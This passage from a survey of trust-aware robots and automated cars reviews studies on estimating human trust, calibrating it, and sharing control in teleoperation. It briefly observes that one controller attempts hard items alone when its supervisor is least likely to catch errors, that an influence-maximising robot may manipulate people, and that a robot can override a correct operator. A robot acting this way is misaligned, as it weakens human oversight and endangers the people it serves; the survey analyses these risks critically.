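Mangalindan and colleagues let their grocery robot ask for help with an item it might fail to collect, an option the arm on the table did not have. The robot earns 3 points for collecting an item unaided and loses 4 for a failure. It earns 1 point if it asks the supervisor to take the controls, and nothing if the supervisor interrupts. On difficult items it succeeds 75% of the time, so an uninterrupted attempt is worth 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points on average. The supervisor lets it continue 94% of the time under high trust and 43% under low trust, so an attempt is worth 1.18 and 0.54 points respectively, while asking is worth 1 point in either case.

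The robot should therefore try by itself only if the probability of high trust exceeds 0.73. Mangalindan and colleagues arrived at the same threshold with a full POMDP that also counts each action's effects on later trust, so those effects seem to have mattered little here. The penalty for failure matters much more. If it were more than 5 points instead of 4, asking would be better on every difficult item, however much the supervisor trusted the robot.

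With 18 people, the policy reached a median score of 84, against 69 for a robot that never asked. The researchers did not test a robot that always asked on difficult items. By their estimates, it would have been a nearly equal choice of baseline, because for a robot that ignores trust, attempting a difficult item is worth 1.02 points and asking is worth 1. They also suggest that asking can repair trust. In their model, a request on a difficult item turns low trust into high trust with probability 0.13, but the standard error is 0.17, so the true effect could be zero.

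A related controller takes account of how busy the supervisor is. Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024), in *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, had 11 people follow a moving ball with the mouse while they supervised the robot. From the data they estimated both trust and engagement in the side task, which they measured by how well people tracked the ball. For difficult items, the probability of letting the robot carry on is

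1 / (1 + e^(−(0.20 × trust + 0.40 × engagement − 2.7)))

with engagement on a scale from 0 to 10 and reported trust on an 11-point scale. At a trust of 7, a person with an engagement of 9 lets the robot carry on 91% of the time, and one with an engagement of 5 only 67% of the time. A robot that looked only at interventions would attribute that gap to trust, although trust is the same in both cases.

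The controller asks for help with difficult items when engagement is below 5, or when trust is below a threshold. That threshold falls as engagement rises, since a busy supervisor is less likely to interrupt. This suits the scoring system, which gives more points for an uninterrupted attempt than for a request. It also means the robot tries difficult items alone when its supervisor is least likely to catch a mistake. In a test with five people, the controller reached a median score of 65.75, against 57 for a robot that never asked, and supervisors interrupted it 16 times, compared with 23. Five people are too few to estimate the size of the benefit reliably.

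### Choosing how much to show

In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) leave every decision to the person and adjust only the information the person receives. Online participants searched buildings for gunmen. Each building took 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy armour, but meeting a gunman in light armour added 20 seconds. A robot that was right 70% of the time recommended which armour to wear. It could give only its finding and recommendation, add a bar showing the level of danger it had detected, or add both the bar and seven thermal images.

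The system infers trust from whether people follow the recommendation and workload from how long they take to respond. In the fitted model, people with high trust agree with the robot 98% of the time and people with low trust disagree more than 99% of the time. Trust in this model is therefore nearly the same as compliance, and the model cannot represent someone who distrusts the robot but follows its advice as a precaution.

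When accuracy matters much more than speed, the controller shows the thermal images to people whose trust is probably very high. In most situations, the images were also the display most likely to move people from high trust to low trust. Like the staged failures, the images can correct overtrust, but they do it with evidence that people can check.

In tests with 197 people, always showing the images led to the best decisions but slow responses. The adaptive displays fell between the fullest and the barest fixed displays on both decision quality and speed, and where they fell depended on how heavily the designers weighted accuracy against speed. One of them led to better decisions than the fixed middle display but slower responses. The method lets a designer choose a compromise between accuracy and speed, which is a more modest achievement than improving both.

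### Planners with the wrong model of the person

All these planners depend on a model that may not fit the next user. Zahedi and colleagues varied the monitoring rates and other settings in their model and found that most combinations led to the same policy, in which the robot does what the supervisor expects while trust is low and takes the most efficient route once trust is high. This shows that the policy is stable, but not how well it works with people whose trust changes in some other way.

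A more recent study in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) tested related errors by giving robots a right or wrong model of their partner's attitude to risk. For instance, a robot might assume that a risk-averse person was risk-seeking. With real partners, the wrong model lowered the robot's average trustworthiness ratings, and trust declined over time. The planner's error therefore changed the trust that a trust-aware robot would be trying to estimate.

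A robot's model of a person can also start out right and become wrong. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, give the example of a self-driving car that merges in front of other drivers on the assumption that they will slow down. The drivers slow down the first few times, but later they may speed up to block the car. The researchers' method keeps several possible models of how the person adapts, and updates the probability of each during the interaction. Over more than 25 repeated interactions, with 11 people in a drone task and 20 in a driving simulator, it maintained the robot's influence better than existing methods. However, it measures success by the robot's reward, so a more accurate model of the person does not resolve the concern that the robot is manipulating them.

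The models of trust may also distinguish too few kinds of failure. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), people's trust after a robot's failure depended on the type of failure, on whether the robot showed awareness of it, and on the combination of the two. Chen's model distinguishes a dropped can from a dropped glass, but it doesn't account for whether the robot acknowledged the failure. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) partly addresses this by using the robot's attempts to repair trust through communication as an input to a hidden-trust model.

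None of these additions lets the robot detect whether its partner is looking. The planner in *Integrating Field of View in Human-Aware Collaborative Planning* (2025) represents the person's position, orientation and knowledge, along with a hidden variable for what the person intends to do next. It does not estimate trust, but if a trust model also recorded which way the person was facing, the robot could ignore the absence of an intervention from someone whose back was turned. A person can face something without paying attention to it, so systems for drivers also measure gaze and physiology.

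## Estimating a driver's trust in a simulated automated car

Interventions were the robot arm's only evidence about its partner, but a car can also record where its driver looks, how long the driver leaves the automation on, and how well the driver is doing in any game on the car's screen. *Improving Collaboration Between Drivers and Automated Vehicles with Trust Processing Methods*, Azevedo-Sa's doctoral thesis at the University of Michigan, combines a method for estimating drivers' trust from their behaviour with a method for correcting that trust.

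### From behaviour to a running estimate

To build the estimator, the researchers put 80 people in a simulator with conditional automation. The car kept its lane, held its speed and braked for obstacles, but it could not steer around an abandoned vehicle. When it detected one, it signaled the driver to take over. The rest of the time, drivers searched a second screen for a letter Q among many Os and earned a point for each one they found. If they ignored the signal, the car braked by itself and they lost five points.

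Each person drove twice, with 12 events per drive. In one group every alarm was genuine. The other groups had four faults per drive, either all false alarms, all missed obstacles, or two of each.

Between events, the system measured the share of time the driver spent looking at the search task, the share of time the automation was on, and the rate at which the driver scored points. The researchers assumed that all three rise with trust. To get trust values to compare with these measurements, they had drivers stop after each event and report on a five-step scale how their trust had changed. A questionnaire after the drive gave a final trust level between 0 and 100, and the researchers worked backwards from it, counting each step of the scale as 3 points.

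Their model of trust resembles Lee and Moray's equation for plant operators:

T(k+1) = a × T(k) + b1 × (true alarm) + b2 × (false alarm) + b3 × (miss) + random variation

Each term in brackets is 1 if that event has just happened and 0 otherwise. A second set of equations links trust to the three behaviours, again with random variation.

A Kalman filter puts the two sets together. Engineers use this procedure to follow a quantity that they cannot measure directly, such as the exact position of an aircraft on a noisy radar. The filter first predicts trust from its previous estimate and the latest event. It then works out which level of trust would best explain the driver's behaviour and moves its prediction part of the way towards that level. If we treat the three behaviours as a single measurement, the correction is

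new estimate = prediction + K × (level suggested by behaviour − prediction)

where K is the variance of the prediction divided by the sum of both variances. A variance is the square of the typical error, so the filter gives more weight to whichever source is more precise.

Suppose the model predicts a trust of 60 after a false alarm, with a typical error of 10. The driver then spends enough time on the search task to suggest a trust of 80, with a typical error of 20. K is 100 / (100 + 400) = 0.2, and the new estimate is 60 + 0.2 × 20 = 64. Its typical error is about 9, slightly less than the prediction's 10. The filter repeats these steps after every event, and the driver doesn't have to answer any questions.

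### How close the estimates came

The researchers fitted the model to 76 participants and tested the filter on the remaining four, one from each group. The root-mean-square error stayed below 10 points out of 100 for one of them and below 20 for the other three. The estimates generally improved during a drive, but for one person the estimate still had not reached the reported trust after 12 events.

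An error of 10 or 20 points is large compared with the changes the filter is meant to track. On the researchers' scale, a driver whose trust "decreased significantly" after an event lost 6 points. With errors that large, the filter could distinguish a confident driver from a wary one, but it could not reliably measure how a single false alarm changed either driver's trust.

One of the four drivers also shows how the method can fail. After a false alarm, this driver reported less trust but then used the automation more, looked at the search task more and scored better at it. The filter's calculation was correct, but its trust estimate rose because the driver's behaviour did not reflect the drop in reported trust.

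The model's inputs include false alarms and misses, so the car also has to detect its own mistakes. When a car misses an obstacle, it doesn't detect the error right away. The researchers suggest that it could do so moments later, when its sensors get a closer view, or that the driver could report the error. Until then, the miss wouldn't lower the model's prediction of the driver's trust.

### Encouraging and warning the driver

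In Azevedo-Sa, Jayaraman and colleagues (2020), *Context-Adaptive Management of Drivers' Trust in Automated Vehicles*, the car uses a trust estimate to choose how it talks to the driver. It compares the estimate with its own ability in the present situation. If the driver seems to trust it too little, it switches to an encouraging style of communication, and if the driver seems to trust it too much, it warns them. We can write the rule schematically, with A for the car's ability on the same scale as trust and d for a tolerance:

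- encourage if estimated trust < A − d
- warn if estimated trust > A + d
- otherwise do neither

The car's ability, A, depends on the situation, so the same driver can need opposite messages within minutes. With a tolerance of 10, a driver whose trust is 55 trusts the car too little on a clear motorway, where its ability is 80, and too much in fog that cuts its ability to 40.

The scheme raised the trust of drivers who trusted the car too little and lowered the trust of those who trusted it too much. Azevedo-Sa and colleagues report that it cut the average time drivers spent with miscalibrated trust by about 40%. Better-calibrated trust should also help drivers supervise the car and respond to takeover requests, but this result concerns their attitudes and doesn't show that either improved.

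An error in the trust estimate can lead the car to send the wrong message. Suppose the car's ability is 70, the driver's true trust is 85 and the estimate is 20 points too low, at 65. With no tolerance for a gap between trust and ability, the car encourages someone who already trusts it too much. If the driver's true trust were 55 and the estimate were 20 points too high, at 75, the car would warn someone who already trusts it too little. That warning would make the driver somewhat less comfortable and perhaps less likely to use the automation. Mistaken encouragement is more dangerous, because a reassured driver may look at the road even less. The car's estimate of its own ability can also be wrong. If it is too high, the car will encourage too much trust even when it estimates the driver's trust accurately.

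A wrong estimate of the driver's trust does limited damage because it changes only what the car tells the driver. The driver still decides whether to use the automation and can ignore a message that makes no sense.

### If the same estimate decided who drives

If a designer made the car return control to drivers who trust it too much, because the automation may fail, the rule would give control to the people least ready for it. The filter estimates high trust when a driver looks at another screen, leaves the automation on and does well at a game, which are signs that the driver is not watching the road.

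The invented probabilities from the decision rule illustrate the loss: 0.90 for the car, 0.97 for an attentive driver and 0.70 for a distracted one. Suppose half of the drivers have high estimated trust and are absorbed in the search task, while the other half watch the road. If we ignore any loss from the transfer itself, the policies compare as follows.

| Policy | Risk with high-trust drivers | Risk with low-trust drivers | Average risk |
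|---|---|---|---|
| The car always keeps control | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Hand over when estimated trust is high | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Hand over when estimated trust is low | 10% | 3% | 6.5% |

The last policy works only if drivers with low trust are paying attention. Drivers also look away because they are tired or because a child is crying in the back. If a quarter of the low-trust drivers were as unready as the absorbed ones, the average risk of handing over to this group would be 9.75%, and doing so would have almost no benefit over leaving the car in control.

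The trust estimate also changes too slowly to show whether a driver is ready to steer. The model holds trust constant between events, and with 12 events in a drive of 10 to 15 minutes, the estimate changes about once a minute. A driver's readiness can change in the second it takes to look down. With a K of 0.2, the filter is also designed to move only a fifth of the way towards what the latest behaviour suggests. That is sensible for an attitude that changes slowly, but the driver's present gaze, which driver monitoring systems in production cars already track, is better evidence of readiness than the trust estimate that the filter derives from it.

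Azevedo-Sa's thesis treats correcting drivers' trust and using trust to allocate tasks between a person and a robot as separate problems. It offers a complete solution to the first but describes the second as open. As a step towards solving the second, it proposes a different quantity, the probability that a given agent will succeed at a given task. This probability can be used directly to calculate expected costs, as rH and rA are in the decision rule.

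A trust estimate could also influence a transfer without deciding it. Jeevanandam and Jain (2026) suggest in *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation* that a driver who trusts the car more than it deserves may need an earlier takeover request. If the estimate is too high, the request only comes sooner than necessary. If it is too low, an inattentive driver gets the usual warning time, which is no worse than having no estimate, provided the car never shortens that time for drivers who seem wary.

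*Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust* (Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues, 2021) describes a planner that uses the driver's trust to choose a route. Like the robot arm's planner, it treats trust as a hidden state, and it predicts where the driver will take over from the car. Someone who distrusts the car around pedestrians might get a longer route by motorway. The researchers built the model from the answers of 100 people who watched driving videos online, then tested it on 22 people in a simulator, half of whom drove a route planned without considering trust. Those on the trust-based route generally gave more positive answers in a survey afterwards. With only 11 people per group, the study cannot establish much. The survey also does not show whether the planner estimated trust correctly, although a wrong estimate would only lead to a detour.

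### When drivers say one thing and do another

All of these estimators need a record of drivers' actual trust, and most take it from questionnaires. In *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021) tested whether people's answers match their behaviour. Their 42 student participants watched simulated videos of an automated car approaching hazards such as a broken-down lorry or a merging vehicle. One group first saw ten videos in which the car handled every hazard, which was meant to produce overtrust, while the other saw ten in which it failed.

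Both groups then watched 20 more videos in which the car failed once, four times or six times, for accuracies of about 95%, 80% and 70%. Everyone saw all three versions, in sessions two days apart. Each video paused for nine seconds before the car acted, and participants said whether they would take over. They could change their answer after seeing what the car did. They then rated their trust in that situation on six questions.

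In both groups, people's trust ratings adjusted to the car's accuracy within a few minutes of new evidence, but the first ten videos still had some effect on their decisions. People who had started with successes agreed with the car more often, meaning that they took over when it was going to fail and left it alone when it wasn't. People who had started with failures were less likely to change their decision after seeing what the car did.

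The agreement score mixes trust with the car's accuracy. Someone who never takes over agrees with the 95% car in 19 of 20 videos and with the 70% car in 14, without judging any situation. Someone who always takes over agrees in one and six videos, respectively. The first group's higher agreement may therefore mean only that they took over less often. Most of the failures also happened in fog or snow, so an observant participant could raise the score by watching the weather.

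Still, the gap between the groups matters for a car that infers trust from behaviour. Two drivers who would give the same trust rating today may behave differently because one of them had a good first week with the car, and the car would then estimate their trust differently. That difference is useful for predicting whether they will take over. But if the car uses its estimates to correct drivers' attitudes, it may try to correct a driver whose attitude is already right. Given Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance, this gap is to be expected, and more precise sensors would not close it.

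The participants also only watched video, and they could say "I would take over" while it was paused, without consequences and without having to steer. Ayoub and colleagues therefore measured a stated intention, which may differ from what the same people would do at 110 km/h.

### Trust and the quality of takeovers

Simulator studies generally find that drivers who trust the car watch the road less. Ayoub and colleagues cite an experiment by Hergeth and colleagues in which drivers with more trust checked the road less often during a side task. De Winter and colleagues describe drivers braking late after the automation had been perfectly reliable, which may fit this pattern.

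Some studies make the link between trust and takeover performance hard to test because they measure trust through behaviour that could also count as performance. In *Situational Awareness, Drivers Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance* (2019), drivers whose car kept them informed reported more trust than drivers who got no information. The researchers also measured trust through behaviour, including how long drivers waited to take control after a stopped car appeared and how close they came to it before changing lanes. A safety engineer could use the same two measures to grade the takeover. A driver who waits a long time and gets close to the stopped car would then show high trust and poor performance by definition, so the data couldn't show whether one leads to the other.

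Gaze is ambiguous for a different reason, since it also depends on what the driver is doing. In *Vehicle Automation Field Test* (2020), which studied drivers in a real car, they kept their eyes on the road when they had no side task and became especially absorbed when writing on a phone, perhaps because writing takes more concentration or occupies the hands. Their activity also changed their reaction time to a takeover request. The researchers interpreted the absorption as trust. But a driver who puts the phone away may trust the car as much as before, and an estimator that relies on gaze would still lower its estimate. The Michigan simulator study avoided much of this problem by giving everyone the same search task, which a car on the road cannot do.

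Takeovers also change the trust that the car estimates. Ayoub and colleagues report that, in a study by Hergeth and colleagues, trust fell sharply after the first takeover request and then rose again up to the eighth. They also describe an experiment by Schwarz and colleagues in which people who had met no takeover requests on their first drive did not lower their trust when requests came on the second. An uneventful start can therefore leave a driver with trust that later events barely change. Messages may help, as Okamura and colleagues found that simple cues, shown when needed, allowed overtrusting participants to adjust.

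### Reading trust from the body

Sensors on the body might avoid the ambiguity of gaze. In *PPTP*, Guo, Fan and colleagues (2025) tried this with thirty people who took turns with a robot arm to stack ten blocks, moving their own blocks by controlling the arm remotely. Sensors recorded their heartbeat, skin conductance and shoulder muscle activity. After each block, the participants answered a trust questionnaire, and a neural network learned to predict their answers.

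| Signals used | Accuracy on three levels of trust |
|---|---|
| Shoulder muscles | 70.4% |
| Stability of the construction | 73.1% |
| Heartbeat | 77.1% |
| Skin conductance | 77.3% |
| All body signals | 78.5% |
| All body signals and stability | 81.1% |

With all the signals, the network also reached 74.3% accuracy on a finer scale of seven levels. Body signals carry information about the questionnaire answers, but the table shows that a camera could supply much of it. The network was right 73.1% of the time using only how crookedly the blocks were stacked, and adding body sensors raised this by eight percentage points.

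It is also unclear whether the sensors detected trust. The researchers varied trust by varying the task's difficulty. In the easiest task people saw the blocks directly, and in the hardest they worked from upside-down camera images. Trust in the robot was lowest in the easiest task and highest in the hardest, possibly because people valued its help more when they struggled. Mental workload also rose with difficulty, so a network that had learned to recognise effort from a fast heartbeat and damp skin would estimate trust well in this experiment. In a car, however, a driver who distrusts the automation and watches it anxiously may be working hard, and a network trained on the block tasks could classify that effort as trust.

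Carmakers are nonetheless interested in estimating drivers' trust. Cranfield University and Jaguar Land Rover collaborated on *Physiological Assessment of Driver Trust in Automated Vehicles Under Distinct Driving Styles*, by Li, Hu and colleagues (2026).

### New drivers and other days

An estimator in a commercial car would be used with drivers who took no part in its development. The Michigan filter used the same average parameters for every driver, which seemed to fit one of its four test drivers better than the other three. The researchers recommend adapting the parameters to each driver and updating them as the driver gets used to the car. Their participants were mostly young students with a lot of video game experience, so the average parameters may not fit older drivers.

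*Inferring Takeover and Trust in SAE Level 2 Automated Vehicles*, a Purdue University thesis, compared the same drivers in two sessions a week apart and found that their trust changed in different ways in each. A single model may be able to capture both patterns, in which case the car would not need a new model every week.

Jeevanandam and Jain, also at Purdue, fit a separate model to each driver. They estimate trust, perceived risk and workload, after first determining which of the three influence that driver's use of the automation. The Kalman filter assumes that errors follow a bell curve of known width, but one driver doesn't provide enough data to establish that curve. Jeevanandam and Jain assume only that errors stay within certain limits, so their estimate is a range instead of a single number.

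For example, suppose the model estimates that a driver's trust is between 0.55 and 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1. At a red light, the driver reports 0.75. If reports can be off by up to 0.10, including rounding, true trust is between 0.65 and 0.85. The two ranges overlap from 0.65 to 0.80, so that becomes the new range. Whether the driver is using the automation can narrow it further. The method does not need reports at regular intervals, so it suits a car that can ask for them only when it has stopped.

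In a simulator test with 20 drivers, the ranges were consistent with the test data at least 75% of the time for most people. Wide ranges are more easily consistent than narrow ones, so predicting the drivers' later choices is a more useful test. Jeevanandam and Jain predicted whether each person would be using the automation 15, 30, 45 and 60 seconds later. Their predictions were better than those of a particle filter, which tracks many weighted guesses, and a model that received no new measurements. Their advantage grew as they predicted further ahead.

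These results come from drivers whose data helped shape the model, and the analysis left out the first part of the drive, when they were still getting used to the automation. A new driver would have to answer questions for a while before the car could estimate their trust, and the car would not detect overtrust in the first few minutes. The automation in this experiment also never failed, although the drivers didn't know that. The same was true in Sheng and colleagues' planner study. Drivers can hardly trust such a car too much, only too little, so neither study tested its estimates on overtrusting drivers, the ones a takeover system most needs to identify.

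## Remote-controlled robots that weigh trust in both directions

The Michigan car estimated how much its driver trusted it, but not how much it could rely on the driver. Some designs for remote-controlled robots estimate both. The operator sits elsewhere and steers with a joystick while watching a camera picture, and software can also steer the robot. In *Mutual Trust Based Scheduling for (Semi)autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, an early design for people who run several robots at once, Wang, Shi and colleagues proposed that mutual trust should govern both how much people use the robots and how readily the robots accept commands. A robot that underestimates how reliable its operator is can resist a command that would have kept it out of trouble.

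### Trust in the steering and in the joystick

Saeidi, Wagner and Wang (2017), in *A Mixed-Initiative Haptic Teleoperation Strategy for Mobile Robotic Systems*, built a blended-control system that uses two trust values. The operator's trust in the robot scales the steering commands of both parties. The robot's trust in the operator scales the force feedback, the push that a motorised joystick gives the operator's hand. Schematically,

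command = (1 − s) × operator's command + s × robot's command

force on the hand = g × feedback force

where s depends on the operator's trust in the robot and g on the robot's trust in the operator.

Software calculates these values, so operators don't have to rate their trust. *Trust-Based Control and Motion Planning for Multi-Robot Systems* (Wang, 2017) lists the system among those with time-series trust models, which include Lee and Moray's equation. Wang automates the division of work because people who trust the robot too much or too little give it the wrong share, which lowers performance and adds to their own workload. The calculated value is meant to be more objective than the operator's own feeling, so it is partly a trust estimate and partly a measure of how much trust the robot deserves. If the operator feels differently, the robot may take a larger or smaller share than they would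 have chosen.

Scaling the forces can make the system unstable. The joystick and the robot exchange forces and speeds, and force times speed is power. If a changing trust value made the joystick return 1.2 joules for every joule the operator put in, the movement would have two and a half times its original energy after five rounds, and the joystick would start to shake. Delays on the radio link can have the same effect. Saeidi and colleagues prevent this by keeping the system passive, so that it never gives out more energy than it has taken in. A wrong trust value then cannot make the system unstable, although it can still give too much control to the wrong party.

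In an experiment with 30 people, performance was 12.8% higher and workload 10.7% lower with the new system than when operators set the robot's share themselves. Operators were more satisfied with the new system than with the manual method or a method that set the share by optimisation, and they trusted it 10.1% more than the optimisation method. These figures are for the whole system, so they don't show whether using the robot's trust in the operator improved results beyond what automating the shares achieved.

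Overestimating the operator's trust can also do more harm than misjudging the operator's reliability, because the robot may then steer more than it should. An error about reliability changes only the push on the joystick, which the operator can resist by hand.

*Trust-Based Control, Decision-Making, and Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration Systems* (Wang, 2018) describes an extension to a group of robots that follow a leader. The robot with the highest trust value becomes the leader, and the operator drives it. The joystick's force feedback lets the operator feel where the leader is relative to its neighbours, and the robots' trust in the operator again scales the force.

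### Weights that change gradually

Blending works badly when the two parties want different things. If the operator steers 30° left to pass a pillar and the robot steers 30° right, equal weights send the robot straight into it. *Reconciling Conflicting Intents* (2024), from Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an and the University of Liverpool, addresses such conflicts with trust in both directions. A Kalman filter, the procedure that tracked drivers' trust in the Michigan simulator, estimates both values. The controller then repeatedly plans a short stretch of the route, drives the beginning of it and plans again. We can write the quantity it minimises schematically as

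w × (departure from the operator's wishes) + (1 − w) × (departure from the robot's plan)

and the trust values change the weights. Because the controller compares whole paths, it can reject one that ends at the pillar, which a simple average of two steering angles cannot do.

Twenty people tried the system in a navigation task, along with a version that simply switched control between them and the robot. With the trust-based system, their workload was 14.3% lower and they rated its usability 9.9% higher. It also balanced quick responses with smooth driving. But the trust-based system also shifted control gradually, and people may find gradual changes easier to handle than abrupt ones even when trust doesn't set the weights. Measuring how much the trust estimates contributed would require a comparison with a gradual controller that doesn't use them.

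### Rating people and robots on one scale

A system that weighs one party's trust against the other's must measure both on the same scale. The Michigan group behind the driver-trust filter published a model for this in 2021. The model describes each task by the capabilities required and each agent, human or robot, by the capabilities it has, all on scales from 0 to 1. It defines trust as the probability that the agent will succeed at the task, so it can describe a person's trust in a robot, a robot's trust in a person, and a robot's confidence in itself.

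The robot doesn't know an agent's capabilities exactly, so it keeps a range for each, from a lower limit L to an upper limit U. If a task requires a level R of some capability, the robot's trust is 1 when R is below L and 0 when R is above U. In between it is

(U − R) / (U − L)

and the robot multiplies the results for all the capabilities the task needs. For people's trust in robots, the model replaces the sharp comparison between requirement and capability with a smooth curve.

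In this invented example, the robot rates its operator and itself on two capabilities, spotting hazards and steering precisely. For spotting hazards, it rates the operator between 0.6 and 1.0 and itself between 0.2 and 0.8. For steering, it rates the operator between 0.4 and 0.8 and itself between 0.7 and 0.9.

| Task | Hazard spotting required | Steering required | Trust in the operator | Trust in itself |
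|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing rubble | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56 | 0.17 × 1 = 0.17 |
| Driving down a narrow, clear corridor | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 × 0.50 = 0.50 | 0.83 × 1 = 0.83 |

A single trust score for each agent would hide the reversal between the two tasks. The model can also show where an operator trusts the robot too much. An operator who rated the robot between 0.6 and 1.0 for spotting hazards would, by the same formula, give it a 75% chance in the rubble, far above the robot's own estimate of 17%. In the corridor, the gap would be much smaller, with the operator's estimate at 100% and the robot's at 83%.

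Ali, Azevedo-Sa and colleagues (2021), in *Using Trust for Heterogeneous Human-Robot Team Task Allocation*, use the model to decide who does each task. In their simplest version, failure earns nothing, and the value of giving the task to an agent is

trust × reward for success − cost of using that agent

With a reward of 10 and a cost of 3 for the operator and 1 for the robot, the rubble is worth 2.6 with the operator and 0.7 with the robot. The corridor is worth 2.0 with the operator and 7.3 with the robot, so the operator gets the rubble and the robot gets the corridor. This is equivalent to the earlier decision rule, which gives the operator a task only if their advantage in expected reward exceeds the extra cost of using them.

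This calculation uses only the robot's view and leaves out the person's trust in the robot. Ali and colleagues plan to add that trust, along with a negotiation for cases where the two disagree about who should do a task. They warn that without negotiation, one agent may interrupt another during a task.

The evidence for the model is stronger for people's trust than for the robot's. The Michigan group had 284 people watch videos of a simulated car attempting three driving tasks and then rate their trust in it to do a fourth. The model's average error was 0.196 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.220 and 0.280 for two earlier models. The researchers tested the robot's side only in simulation. In Ali and colleagues' example, the estimated ranges closed in on an agent's true capabilities after 800 observed tasks, far more than most operators would perform before the robot needed a useful estimate.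 The simulated agent's abilities also stayed constant, so the researchers did not test how well the model tracks someone who becomes tired or distracted.

Estimating an operator's state at a given moment takes other signals. *The ATTUNE model for Artificial Trust Towards Human Operators* (2024) combines measures of the operator's attention, intended direction, actions and performance into a running value for the robot's trust in the operator. The researchers tested the model on recordings of an earlier trial, in which people drove a robot through a simulated disaster. The robot in the recordings did not act on these trust values, so the test could not show how operators would react if it did.

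### The operator who swerves for no visible reason

Suppose that a robot used both kinds of trust to set the operator's weight in blended control. Let m be the robot's trust in the operator and h the operator's trust in the robot, and let the operator's weight be

m / (m + h)

This rule is an illustration, and none of the systems above uses it. With m = 0.8 and h = 0.4, the operator's weight is 0.8 / 1.2 = 0.67. If the robot wrongly estimates m as 0.2, the weight falls to 0.2 / 0.6 = 0.33.

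Suppose the operator sees a hole in the floor that the robot's sensors miss. The operator steers 30° to the left, while the robot's planned path goes straight ahead. Avoiding the hole takes a turn of at least 15°. If the operator's command has a weight of 0.67, the robot turns 20° and avoids the hole. But if the robot rates its operator by how closely they follow its planned path, the swerve lowers that rating. If the weight drops to 0.33 as a result, the robot turns only 10° and drives into the hole.

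The operator may notice that the robot is turning too little and steer harder. At a weight of 0.33, a 15° turn takes 45° on the joystick, which looks even more erratic. If m then drops to 0.1, the weight drops to 0.2 and the operator needs 75°. A fall in the operator's trust could reverse the process, because with m at 0.2 and h down to 0.1, the weight is back at 0.67. But the robot would have to detect the loss of trust before reaching the hole, and the trust estimators for drivers updated only about once a minute.

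In this example, not knowing about the hole makes the robot both overrate its own plan and underrate the person who departs from it. In the decision rule, rA is then too high and rH too low, so the operator loses influence exactly when the robot most needs correcting. Measuring the operator's steering more precisely would not help, because the robot still wouldn't know about the hole.

The capability model can go wrong in a similar way. Under its simple update rule, when an agent fails at a task that should have been well within its abilities, the lower limits of its ranges drop to the levels the task required. Suppose the operator swerves because they have spotted a hazard, but the robot treats the swerve as a failure to drive across a clear floor, which it rates as requiring 0.2 for spotting hazards and 0.3 for steering. The operator's ranges widen to 0.2–1.0 and 0.3–0.8, and the robot's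 trust in them for the rubble falls from 0.56 to 0.23. Giving them the rubble is now worth −0.8, so the robot takes it on with a 17% chance of success. The Michigan group also describes a version that fits the ranges to the whole record of successes and failures, in which one misjudged swerve would count for less.

A better use of trust would be to ask what the swerve reveals about the floor. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 2% chance of an unseen hazard, and its operator swerves 95% of the time when there is one and 5% of the time when there isn't. After a swerve, the chance of a hazard is

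(0.02 × 0.95) / (0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.28

If falling into a hole is much worse than a short detour, the robot should follow the operator. For an operator who swerves needlessly 30% of the time, the chance of a hole would be only 6%. The robot's trust in the operator still matters, but the robot has to base it on the operator's earlier record, not on the manoeuvre in question. In the formal argument for deferring to people who make mistakes, their actions also count as information.

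The m/(m + h) rule has other faults. It gives equal weights whether both values are 0.9 or both are 0.1, although at 0.1 neither party thinks it can rely on the other and stopping might be wiser. It also reduces an operator's weight for trusting the robot, even if that trust is mistaken. No experiment seems to have tested a two-way trust system with an operator who avoids a hazard that the robot cannot see. The closest evidence comes from a robot in Birmingham whose map omitted a box.

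### When either side can take control

Blended control requires the operator to keep a hand on the joystick all the time. Rescue workers often have other tasks to do while their robot drives, such as telling the team where a victim is, and switched control lets them do those tasks. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, operators drove robots entirely by hand, even though the robots had some autonomous functions. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2021), in *Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots*, attribute this to a lack of trust.

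At the University of Birmingham they built a mixed-initiative switcher, meaning that both the operator and the software can start a transfer. The robot either follows the joystick or drives itself to a point on the map. A planner with an idealised map calculates how fast the robot should be moving towards its goal, and the software compares that with its actual forward speed. It smooths the difference so that brief errors count for little:

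E(t) = 0.06 × latest error + 0.94 × E(t − 1)

When E reaches about 0.07 metres per second, the software passes control to the other party. The researchers chose this threshold by replaying earlier trials and finding the value that best matched when people had switched. The software caps each error at 0.1 metres per second, so if a robot had been driving perfectly and then stopped, E would reach 0.07 at the 20th measurement.

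This switcher measures how well the party in control is doing and assumes the other would do better, without estimating trust in either direction. The cruder triggers that Scerri and colleagues describe have the same weakness. An added rule makes the switcher wait if the robot is reversing, since whoever is driving is probably trying to get out of a tight spot.

The researchers first tested the switcher in simulation, where 16 people drove a robot through a maze-like arena while noise disturbed its laser scanner in some places and a puzzle distracted the operator in others. They then tested it on a real robot, which 12 people used to search a corridor and offices for hazard signs and for stuffed animals that stood in for victims. The table gives the average time to finish the driving task.

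| Who could switch control | Simulated robot | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (joystick only) | Not tested | 366 s |
| The operator | 419 s | 328 s |
| The software | 392 s | Not tested |
| Either | 374 s | 350 s |

In simulation, people were fastest and had the fewest collisions on average when either the operator or the software could switch control, though the difference in collisions was not significant. But the same people had done the operator-only trials in the same arena seven months earlier, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Most said informally that they trusted the software to take over if they neglected the robot, and one said that even a completely neglected robot would do something useful. This reliance was harmless here because the researchers had told them to put the puzzle first, but it also shows how software that switches control well can make people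 less ready to take it back.

The advantage disappeared with the real robot. Operators who did all the switching themselves were significantly faster than those who had only the joystick. When the software could also switch, operators' times did not differ significantly from those in either other condition.

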